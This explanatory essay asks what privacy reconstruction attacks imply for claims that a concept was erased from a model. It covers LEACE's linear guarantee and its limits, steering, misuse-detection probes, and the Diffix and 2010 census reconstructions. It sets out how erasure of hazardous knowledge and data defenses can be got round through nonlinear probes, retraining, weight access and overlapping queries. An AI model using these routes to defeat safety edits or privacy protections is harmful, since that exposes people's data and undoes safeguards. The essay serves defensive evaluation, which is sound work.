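# What database reconstruction attacks imply for claims that a concept was erased

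## What it means to erase a concept, and why privacy research bears on it

Concept erasure means editing a machine learning model, or what it computes internally, so that nobody can recover a chosen concept from it. The concept may be a personal attribute, such as the gender of someone a text describes, or a whole subject, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives fairness (preventing a classifier from using gender or race) and interpretability (removing a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes) as motives. More recent work aims at safety and tries to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. In each case, a claim that the concept was erased is only as strong as the set of recovery attempts it rules out. Privacy researchers have worked on a very similar problem for more than twenty years.

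### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers at each layer before it produces an output. Such a list is called a *representation*, written here as X. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a passage of text into 768 numbers. Newer models use more. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses lists of 2,048 and 4,096. Any single number may mean nothing to a person. Software built on top of the model often receives only X, not the text, so an eraser can replace X with an edited list, the *erased representation* X′, before the software receives it.

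A *concept*, Z, is a label attached to each input, such as female or male, or toxic or harmless. One standard test case is a set of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Recruiting software may have good reason to predict profession, the *permitted task* W, but not gender. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks on BERT's unedited representations of these biographies. The networks predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a random predictor, and profession with 80.0% accuracy. The two accuracies are not directly comparable because gender has two possible labels and profession has 28.

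A *reader* is any model or rule that tries to recover Z from a release. A *probe* is a reader that an auditor trains to find out whether recovery is possible. The auditor runs inputs with known labels through the model, stores a representation of each, trains a classifier to predict the label from the representation, and scores the classifier on inputs it was not trained on. This takes little compute. In a case study in *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live language model, each run took about four minutes on a laptop, almost all of it spent collecting the representations.

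Probes differ mainly in how flexible they are. A *linear reader* multiplies each number in X by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > threshold

Each number contributes to the sum independently, so a linear reader cannot detect, for example, whether two of the numbers have the same sign. A nonlinear reader can detect such combinations because it has one or more extra layers between the numbers and its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes linear probes, which test whether a property is linearly accessible, from nonlinear probes, which test whether a more expressive mapping can retrieve it.

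Dangerous subjects can be read from a model's internal states in the same way as gender. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained on the internal states of Google's language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The simplest probe tested takes a weighted sum of the internal state at every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the sums over the prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate probe that also keeps track of what came earlier in the conversation. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language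 model that monitored the text. These probes were built for defense, but an adversary could build the same kind of probe and apply it to an erased representation.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several reasons to be cautious about probe results. A successful probe shows that X carries information about Z, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may also have memorised its training labels, so a common control is to assign the labels at random and measure how well the probe still does.

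An erasure audit is more exposed to the opposite error, in which a weak probe misses information that is still there. Someone auditing an eraser, often its inventor, hopes that the probe will fail, and so has less reason to train it well than a researcher studying a model, who usually hopes that it will succeed. Low accuracy is evidence that the concept is absent only to the extent that a better probe would not have scored higher. As a sensible precaution, Akbari and colleagues train several kinds of nonlinear probe on each erased representation and report the highest accuracy.

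### Two ways of measuring what leaks

Accuracy is an awkward measure because its baseline depends on the data. If 90% of comments are harmless, a rule that calls everything harmless scores 90%. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a reader scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. The toxic comment scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

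Real probes score in the same range. The linear probes in *Undercurrent* separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. The test set had 300 comments, so sampling error alone is about 0.02. An AUROC measures how well one particular reader performs, so a linear probe's score of 0.5 on X′ leaves every other reader untested.

*Mutual information* removes the dependence on a particular reader. It is the number of bits that X reveals about Z to a reader of unlimited power:

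I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the concept beforehand, and H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty left once the reader has X. If Z is as unpredictable as a fair coin, H(Z) is one bit. If X is a single number that shows Z correctly half of the time and is blank otherwise, the remaining uncertainty is zero bits in half of cases and one bit in the rest. H(Z | X) is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. When the mutual information is zero, X and Z are statistically independent, and no reader can use X to improve on a guess about Z. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) requires zero mutual information in its definition of perfect erasure.

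Nobody can directly measure the mutual information between a representation and a concept. An auditor has to estimate it from a finite sample, and Belinkov describes training a probe as one way to do so. Belrose and colleagues use a more tractable measure, which counts only the information that predictors from a chosen family can extract. This never exceeds the full mutual information and can be far smaller. In the worst case, they note, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, with all of the information present but no feasible computation able to extract it.

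### Three operations that share a name

Researchers use "erasure" and its near-synonym "unlearning" for at least three different operations. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that "unlearning" alone covers two distinct problems, and that confusing them has led to false expectations, unsuitable baselines and results that are hard to interpret.

*Editing representations before sharing them* usually leaves the model unchanged. Someone runs the model, alters each X to X′ and hands over X′. One such method is LEACE, a formula that stops every linear reader from detecting the concept while changing X as little as possible. The recipient gets lists of numbers, which the eraser wants to keep useful for W. Some methods in this family instead retrain the model to produce cleaner representations. Akbari and colleagues call those methods fine-tuned and the others post-hoc.

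Editing a model after training changes its weights, the numbers it learned. The usual target is *hazardous knowledge*, information that could materially help someone cause serious harm. It is not obvious what counts as success, and Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) open *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* with that problem. Their criterion is that the edited model should write coherent text that the original model would not classify as showing knowledge of the subject. They train the model to respond to text about bioweapons as a novice would, rather than an expert. Other methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text, or scramble the model's internal states when it processes such text. With all of these methods, the recipient gets a working model that they can question and, if they have the weights, train further.

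*Keeping material out of training* means that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a training corpus and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents. With medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, this cut the compute efficiency of models with 1.8 billion parameters 7,000-fold in that domain. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

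A few methods fall between these groups. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes training procedures that confine a subject to designated parts of the network, which the developer can later remove. These procedures also require training from scratch.

### The precedent from privacy

Privacy is a fair precedent for concept erasure because people there also inferred that information was safe when an obvious search didn't find it, and they were wrong. A statistical office that publishes counts and averages withholds every individual record, so the release looks safe to anyone who searches the tables for a particular person. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) collects attacks that start from such "seemingly innocuous released information" and end with private details. *Research highlights*, by the privacy researcher who blogs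 as Ted, recounts that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that enough reasonably accurate statistics let an attacker reconstruct part of the data behind them. Academics responded with differential privacy, a formal limit on how far any one person's record can affect the output. Almost everyone else treated the theorem as a curiosity until the US Census Bureau carried out a reconstruction on its own published tables. People can make the same inference about an erased representation when the evidence for erasure is that one kind of reader failed to find the concept. The parallel is not exact, since a census table describes a fixed set of people and an eraser will go on processing texts that nobody has written yet. But in both cases it is useful to ask what a determined reader could do with everything available.

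### Six attackers

Security researchers make that habit precise with a *threat model*, which states who the attacker is, what they hold, what they can compute and what they want. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities Vassilev lists in slides on these attacks include control over the training data, control over the model and the ability to query it. Without a threat model, "the concept is gone" has no definite meaning, because a release that hides the concept from one attacker can still reveal it to another.

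Six attackers cover most of the situations that matter for erasure.

| Attacker | What they hold | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed linear reader | X′ | Apply a weighted sum and nothing else |
| A recipient free to use any reader | X′ and some labelled examples | Train any probe, linear or not |
| A recipient with side information | X′ and facts from elsewhere about the same people or texts | Join the two |
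| Someone holding several versions | Several edits of the same X, or several releases of one model | Compare and combine them |
| A user who can only ask questions | Access to a model through its prompts | Ask, rephrase, and supply material of their own |
| A holder of the model's weights | The complete model | Inspect every layer, edit it, train it further |

"Attacker" is a technical term that implies no malice. For example, the fixed linear reader may be a scoring rule that a company installed years ago and has no plans to change, and the only worry is that the rule picks up gender by accident. The six attackers are also not ordered from weak to strong, since a user who can only ask questions may know a great deal from other sources, and one person may fill several of the roles. Holding the weights differs from the other roles in practice because a company that keeps its model on its own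 servers can monitor inputs and outputs and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can modify it arbitrarily.

We can therefore judge a claim of erasure only if we know which of the six attackers the eraser's proof or test covered. We also need to know whether any of the others could rebuild Z from what is left, from outside facts, or by comparing several versions. If they could, the remaining questions are what stronger guarantee is available and how much of W would be lost to get it.

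## What a linear erasure guarantee proves

The theorem in *LEACE* limits how well a linear reader can do, as measured by a particular kind of loss, on the data that the eraser learned from. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". That claim would mean complete protection against the fixed linear reader, one of the six attackers.

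The theorem establishes a property called *linear guardedness*. A linear predictor outputs a linear reader's weighted sum plus a constant, without applying the threshold. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex. X′ linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X′ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which doesn't depend on X′.

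### Equal means and zero covariance

Belrose and colleagues proved that X′ linearly guards Z exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Comparing the class means is therefore enough to check a claim about every linear predictor and every convex loss.

In one direction the proof needs only Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Take any linear predictor f and look at the inputs in one class z. Their average loss is at least the loss at their average prediction. Because f is linear, that average prediction is simply f applied to the class mean:

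E[loss(f(X′), Z) | Z = z] ≥ loss(f(E[X′ | Z = z]), z)

If all the class means equal the overall mean μ, then f(μ) is the same for every class, so the predictor does no better than always guessing f(μ).

For the other direction, suppose some coordinate of X′ has different means in two classes. Then a regression on that coordinate alone has lower squared error than the constant guess, so X′ does not guard Z. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy.

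Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance. If a share p of inputs has Z = 1, then for each coordinate i

Cov(X_i, Z) = p(1 − p) (E[X_i | Z = 1] − E[X_i | Z = 0])

and this is zero only if the two means agree. An eraser can thus confirm linear guardedness on its own data by arithmetic, without training a single probe.

### Deriving the formula

Many edits make the means equal. Replacing every representation with zeros does, but it also destroys all other information. LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest change to X, measured by mean squared distance, of any edit that multiplies X by a matrix and adds a constant.

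Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point perpendicularly onto the remaining subspace. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), for example, finds the directions in which X covaries with Z and deletes them. For a concept with two values, it deletes the component of X along the difference between the class means. Belrose and colleagues showed that SAL also achieves linear guardedness if it deletes every direction in which X covaries with Z, but it usually changes X more than necessary.

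Write Σ for the covariance matrix of X and σ for the list of covariances between X and Z. LEACE then works in three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). All directions now have variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Project. In these new coordinates the concept lies along Σ^(−1/2)σ. Delete each point's component in that direction.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

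For a two-valued concept the steps combine into one line, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row:

X′ = X − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

Whitening makes this the smallest edit because whitened coordinates are uncorrelated. Each original number in X is a weighted sum of these coordinates. To remove the covariance with Z, an eraser has to drop the part that correlates with Z. Changing the other parts would only add to the distance.

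Suppose there are four equally likely points, two for each value of the concept Z. The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so only the first coordinate covaries with Z.

| Z | X | Whitened | Projected | X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, −1) | (−1.34, −0.45) | (−0.45, −0.89) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (−0.45, 1.34) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, −1) | (0.45, −1.34) | (−0.45, −0.89) | (−1, −1) |
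| 1 | (2, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 1) |

LEACE maps every (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Each point moves by exactly 1, so the mean squared change is 1. The orthogonal projection instead sets the first coordinate to zero. It moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the others where they were, which gives (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. LEACE does better because x₁ is always x₂ plus or minus 1, and only the plus or minus depends on Z. The second coordinate is therefore a decent estimate of the first that reveals nothing about the concept, and LEACE puts that estimate where the orthogonal projection puts a zero. (Belrose and colleagues give this example with the coordinates swapped.)

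In this example the two classes end up on the same two points, so no classifier of any kind could tell them apart. That happens because of the particular four points in the example, since the theorem guarantees only that the two classes have the same mean.

### Why "convex" matters

Suppose X′ is a single number. When Z = 0 it is −1 or 1, when Z = 1 it is −3 or 3, and all four cases are equally likely. Both classes have mean 0, so X′ linearly guards Z. But the rule "x above 2 means Z = 1" is right 75% of the time, while a constant guess is right half the time. The rule "x above 2 or below −2 means Z = 1" is always right.

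The second rule can succeed because taking the absolute value of a number is not a linear operation. The first rule is linear, but the theorem does not rule it out because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas a convex loss depends on the distance from the threshold. The rule is right at 3, 1 and −1, by distances of 1, 1 and 3, and wrong at −3 by a distance of 5, so the one error is as large as the three successes combined. Logistic regression, which trains on cross-entropy, would learn to ignore x and output 50% for every input.

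*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal class means don't guarantee a chance-level AUROC either. Suppose x is always 0 when Z = 0, and when Z = 1 it is 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −99 in the remaining one. Both classes have a mean of 0, but x predicts Z with an AUROC of 0.99.

Real representations rarely look like this, and linear readers usually do land near chance after LEACE. But the theorem fixes the probe's score only on the data used to fit the eraser. If an audit trains a linear probe on that data until a strictly convex loss stops improving, the probe outputs a constant and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. He et al. note that such a result is no evidence about new data. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) defines linear leakage using a linear probe trained with a convex loss, which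 matches the theorem more closely than most definitions do. The paper presents its results as task preservation at equal linear leakage, not as complete removal.

### The sample, the labels and the layer

LEACE equalises the means only on the sample used to fit it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports, in an implementation note, checking that the remaining covariance is below 10⁻⁸ on the fitting data, but says this check does not guarantee removal on test data.

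On new data some difference nearly always survives, because the eraser had to estimate the difference between the means and got it slightly wrong. In whitened coordinates, each of the d numbers in that estimate has an error with variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the size of the fitting sample. LEACE deletes the estimated direction. The errors in the other d − 1 directions remain, and their squares add up:

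squared remaining difference ≈ (d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

The residual grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. It doesn't depend on the strength of the original signal, as long as that signal was large compared with the error. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples split evenly between the classes, the squared difference is about 0.31. If the classes are bell-shaped, a linear score pointing exactly along the residual would reach an AUROC of 0.65, or 0.55 with 100,000 examples. He and colleagues treat such values as a rough upper reference, since an attacker also has to estimate the direction from limited data.

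Their own measurements fit this. They applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Linear probes always scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On people whom neither the eraser nor the probe had seen, the four models' average scores ranged from 0.538 to 0.554. Their data split implies that each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs, for which the formula gives 0.55 if half of the people have the attribute. Erasure leaves more of a rare attribute behind, and an eraser needs more than five times as many examples to do equally well on a model with 4,096 dimensions as on one with 768.

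The guarantee also covers only the labels used to fit the eraser. It still holds when classes are merged, because if nouns, verbs and adjectives all have the same mean, so does any group of them. But if the eraser was fitted with only the label "noun", singular and plural nouns can still have different means. Given enough data, random labeling errors do little harm to the erasure of a two-valued concept, because they shrink the difference between the means without changing its direction, though errors that depend on the text can change the direction too.

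Finally, the guarantee applies only at the point in the model where the edit is made. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first of twelve blocks in AION-1, a model trained on telescope surveys. Because spatial extent is a continuous quantity, the guarantee covers only squared error. On held-out galaxies, the share of the variation that a linear probe explained (R²) fell from 0.903 to practically zero. After the next block's attention layer had mixed information between tokens, a new linear probe reached an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

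These results don't contradict the theorem, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average over all of a galaxy's tokens. The guarantee held for that average but not for the individual tokens, which attention works on. They could not tell whether the model recomputed the erased information or formed a different version of it. Some of the damage lasted to the end of the network, where a linear probe for the galaxy's redshift (a proxy for its distance) reached 0.865 instead of 0.918. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels produced only a small part of that drop.

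### The 2023 experiments

When LEACE appeared, the main alternatives were INLP and RLACE. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. RLACE optimizes a projection against a linear classifier that is trained to predict the concept. Belrose and colleagues compared all three methods on gender in BERT's representations of the web biographies. After LEACE removed a single dimension, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. RLACE came close to this result, but INLP did not reach chance with a small edit. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

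Erasure reduced the accuracy of a profession classifier only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also narrowed the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised a member of a profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the experimenters refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. A recipient who retrains an ordinary linear model on X′ can thus undo much of the improvement in fairness. Even when the mean representations of women and men are equal over all biographies, their representations can still differ within each profession, and later task-conditional erasers target this difference.

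A second experiment measured how much BERT relies on parts of speech when it fills in missing words. The concept had 18 values, so LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions at a layer. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Erasure with INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Because INLP deleted nearly half of the representation, the harm it did is weak evidence of how much BERT relies on parts of speech in particular.

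Because each edit is small, Belrose and colleagues could erase at every layer of a model, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE at the first layer, edit the states there, run them through to the next layer and fit again. Fitting all the layers on the unedited model would fail, because an edit at one layer changes the states at every later one. They tested the procedure on Meta's LLaMA models and on Pythia, a family of open research models, using 4.2 million tokens for fitting and the same number for evaluation. A separate program supplied the part-of-speech tags. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at each layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

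| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The random control rules out the explanation that deleting any 17 or so directions would badly damage a language model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also note that someone who had only SAL would have overestimated this reliance, because SAL does far more damage while erasing the same concept.

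The same worry applies to LEACE. A rule that predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context, would score 2.66 on Pythia's data, and three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse. Losing part-of-speech information alone seems unlikely to make a model worse than this rule. Some of the damage probably comes from losing other information that shares those directions, or from producing states unlike any that occurred in training. In early runs, LEACE made the states at some layers grow without limit, which an orthogonal projection cannot do. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of SAL's projection wherever the edit would have increased the total variance.

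### Steering turns out to be a form of erasure

Like concept scrubbing, the popular method of *steering* changes how a running model behaves. It edits the model's internal states as the model writes, pushing it toward or away from a concept such as toxicity. The usual steering vector is the mean state when the concept is present minus the mean state when it is absent. In one mode, the developer deletes each state's component along that vector. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that this deletion is exactly LEACE if the states have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations. In other words, it is the middle step of LEACE without the whitening before it or the unwhitening after it.

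Deleting the component along the difference in means makes the class means equal, so it achieves linear guardedness. But because real states are correlated, this orthogonal projection changes them more than necessary (2 instead of 1 in the four-point example). The more familiar kind of steering, which adds the same vector to every state, erases nothing because it shifts both class means equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

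Gaintseva and colleagues also derive the edit that swaps a concept for its opposite, which subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In the four-point example, it sends (−2, −1) to (0, −1) and (0, 1) to (2, 1), so the points with Z = 0 land exactly on those with Z = 1, and vice versa. The nonlinear eraser of Simai and colleagues can also steer, by rebuilding a representation with a different value of the concept. A safety claim about a model steered away from a behaviour by deleting a direction is therefore subject to LEACE's conditions too.

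### Is linear erasure enough for a neural network?

A deep network is not a linear reader, so a proof about linear readers does not obviously show that the network can't use the concept. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure may be enough in practice. Interpretability research has often found that networks encode features in linear subspaces, and if a network both stores and reads a concept linearly, removing the linear information removes what the network uses. Belrose and colleagues also doubt that nonlinear erasure is feasible. Nonlinear erasers based on one kernel (a fixed way of building nonlinear features) had failed to protect against readers based on another. They conjecture that protecting against nonlinear readers in general requires either damaging X or knowing in detail how the data arose.

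The argument depends on how much of the information a network uses is encoded linearly, which the scrubbing experiment does not establish. Removing the linear part greatly worsened the network's performance, but the network may also use a nonlinear part. The AION-1 result is another reason for caution, because a single further layer made the concept linearly readable again.

Belrose and colleagues considered part of speech a very broad concept and wanted tests on much narrower ones, including checks of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They also did not know what would happen if scrubbing became part of training, because an optimiser might get around the constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way.

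Later work gives some reason to take that last doubt seriously. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress images and speech for transmission while hiding attributes such as gender. They point out that, as training continues, an encoder can get around a frozen LEACE edit without a nonlinear code, by moving the private information into linear directions that the edit does not touch. To prevent this, they refit LEACE every five passes through the training data.

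*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) used LEACE to strip image datasets of linear information about what each picture shows, then trained networks from scratch on the edited data. All the networks learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than on the original data, so they rely on linear information when it is available. A stronger edit, which also removes the information in squares and products of pixel values, sometimes backfired. ConvNeXt, a modern architecture, learned faster from that data than from the LEACE-edited data, apparently because the stronger edit had introduced more complicated traces of what each picture shows, which the network learned to use.

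## How individual records were rebuilt from published statistics

As with an erased representation, how much published totals reveal depends on what the reader does with them. Someone who looks at them one at a time may learn nothing about any individual, and someone who combines them may learn everything. Suppose each of three people has a secret, b₁, b₂ or b₃, which is 1 if the person has some illness and 0 otherwise. A hospital publishes two totals:

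b₁ + b₂ = 1
b₂ + b₃ = 2

The second total is possible only if b₂ and b₃ are both 1. The first total then implies that b₁ = 0, so the two totals determine all three secret values.

Even if the hospital holds back the second total because it exposes two people by itself, other totals can still expose people when combined. Suppose it publishes the number of ill people in each possible group of three from a set of four people: 2, 2, 1 and 1. Every group includes both ill and healthy people, so no single total exposes anyone. But each person belongs to three of the four groups, so the totals count every ill person three times, and 6/3 = 2 people are ill. The person left out of a group with two ill people must therefore be healthy, and the person left out of a group with one must be ill.

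### What Dinur and Nissim proved

The obvious defense is to make the published totals inexact. Dinur and Nissim worked out in 2003 how inexact they must be, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains Dinur and Nissim's two attacks. The attacker knows enough about each of the n people in the data to tell them apart, and wants to learn one secret bit about each. The attacker repeatedly picks out a group using the known facts and asks how many of its members have a secret bit of 1. Every answer may be wrong by up to αn people, so with 1,000 people and α = 0.05, an answer may be off by up to 50.

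In the first attack, the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ questions. The attacker then looks for any list of guessed secrets whose totals are all within αn of the published answers. At least one such list exists, because the true secrets qualify. Dinur and Nissim proved that every list that qualifies is wrong about at most 4αn people:

1. Suppose a list is wrong about more than 4αn people. Some of them have a secret of 1 and a guess of 0, and for the rest it is the other way round. One of these two sets must contain more than 2αn people. Call it S.
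2. The attacker asked about every group, so one of the questions was about exactly S. For this group, the true total and the guessed total differ by the full size of S, which is more than 2αn.
3. But both totals are within αn of the same published answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn. This is a contradiction.

The attacker doesn't need to know which group S is. If the answers are off by up to 5%, any list of secrets consistent with them is wrong about at most 20% of people, so the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets. Like a probe's accuracy, this figure should be compared with how often the same guess for everyone would be right.

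The first attack is impractical because it needs more than a billion questions for just 30 people. The second needs only a fixed multiple of n questions, each about a random group. It also replaces the search through all possible lists with linear programming, a fast, standard optimization method. The attacker lets each guess be any number between 0 and 1, finds guesses that fit all the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1.

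The fast attack needs more accurate answers. Suppose a list of guesses is wrong about m people. A random group contains about half of them, and although errors in opposite directions partly cancel, the group's total will typically still be off by about √m or more. If every published answer is within E people of the truth, any list that fits the answers has totals within 2E of the true ones, so m can't be much larger than E². For 10,000 people and answers accurate to within 10, the attacker gets at most a few hundred secrets wrong, depending on the constant. If the answers are accurate only to within 100, the square root of the number of people, the bound is at least 10,000 and guarantees nothing. Surveying a random half of the people gives roughly the same error, so the fast attack works only on answers that are more accurate than a large survey.

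The attacks therefore need many accurate answers about overlapping groups. A histogram puts each person in exactly one bar, so there is little to combine, and its publisher can protect it with far less noise than √n. Ordinary cross-tabulations do overlap enough. Cohen and colleagues give the example of counting people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. The fast attack still works if only three quarters of the answers are accurate.

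Data may not be private even when these attacks fail. Suppose an office secretly picks a random half of the people, computes all its statistics from that half and doubles them. It can answer a huge number of questions to within 5%. If the secrets are like coin flips, an attacker can expect to get at most about 75% of them right, by recovering the whole sampled half and guessing the rest. This is below the first theorem's 80% because a sample can't answer every question well. If asked to count exactly the ill people left out of the sample, the office would answer zero. But the statistics may still completely expose everyone in the sample. Other attacks, which only try to establish whether a given person is in the data, can succeed even when the errors are much larger than √n.

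### Diffix

The theory assumes that the attacker knows everything about everyone except one attribute, an assumption the review *Anonymization* calls an important limitation in practice. It also assumes that the attacker can ask about random groups. Diffix, a commercial system from the startup Aircloak, was a good test of the second assumption because Aircloak had designed it to make such questions useless and paid outsiders who could break it. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes two successful attacks on Diffix.

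Diffix stood between an analyst and a private database and added noise to every count. Without noise, an analyst could count the loans with a certain status among clients 2000 to 3000, repeat the count without client 2744, and learn that client's loan status from the difference. Fresh noise for each query would not have helped much, since the analyst could repeat both queries many times and average the answers. Diffix gave the same noise to queries that selected the same records, and added another layer of noise for each condition in a query. Listing the members of a random group one by one took a number of conditions proportional to n, so the resulting noise was of order √n, just enough to stop the fast attack.

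Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim got around this in 2017 and 2018 by using a single condition to select a random-looking group. Their query doubled each client's number, raised it to the power 0.7 and counted the client if the third decimal digit of the result was below 5. Client 2744 was counted because the result is 414.562…, whose third decimal digit is 2. By changing the constants, they selected a different half of the clients each time, always with little noise. They then used linear programming to work out the loan statuses. On four ranges of client numbers with 455 records, they got every one right.

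Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic on columns whose values mostly belong to one person. In 2020 Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman attacked the new version of Diffix using a database of taxi rides. They used the latitude of the pickup point, which Diffix did not treat as identifying because so many rides had it recorded as zero. They restricted the query to three trip distances, which left about 450 rides, each with a different latitude whose last digits were practically random. The attack recovered whether passengers had paid by cash or card with over 95% accuracy. A variant that worked digit by digit recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in a column exactly. Aircloak then also banned arithmetic inside rounding functions.

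Each fix blocked a particular way of selecting groups but still left a large supply of accurate answers about overlapping groups, which is what matters according to the theory. Cohen and colleagues praise Aircloak's openness but warn that this cycle of attacks and repairs may never end.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The people who attacked Diffix could choose their own questions, whereas a census office decides in advance which tables to publish. According to *Anonymization*, the only documented linear reconstruction from real statistics published this way is the US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables. The fullest account is *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Harvard Data Science Review*, summer 2025).

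In 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on *swapping* to protect confidentiality, exchanging the records of some households with those of households elsewhere. It then published more than 150 billion counts from the swapped file, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. The Bureau considered the individual records in that file too risky to publish as they were, so it released only a sample, with further changes and with locations no more precise than areas of at least 100,000 people. Abowd and colleagues asked whether the protected records could be reconstructed from the published tables.

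The reconstruction used 34 tables of sex, age, race and ethnicity. Every count in a table is a sum over the unknown records, so the tables form a large system of equations with whole-number solutions. Commercial optimization software can solve this system, and a person can solve it by hand for small blocks. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists this person as White, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic, but no table contains the whole description. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and again exactly one set of records fits the tables.

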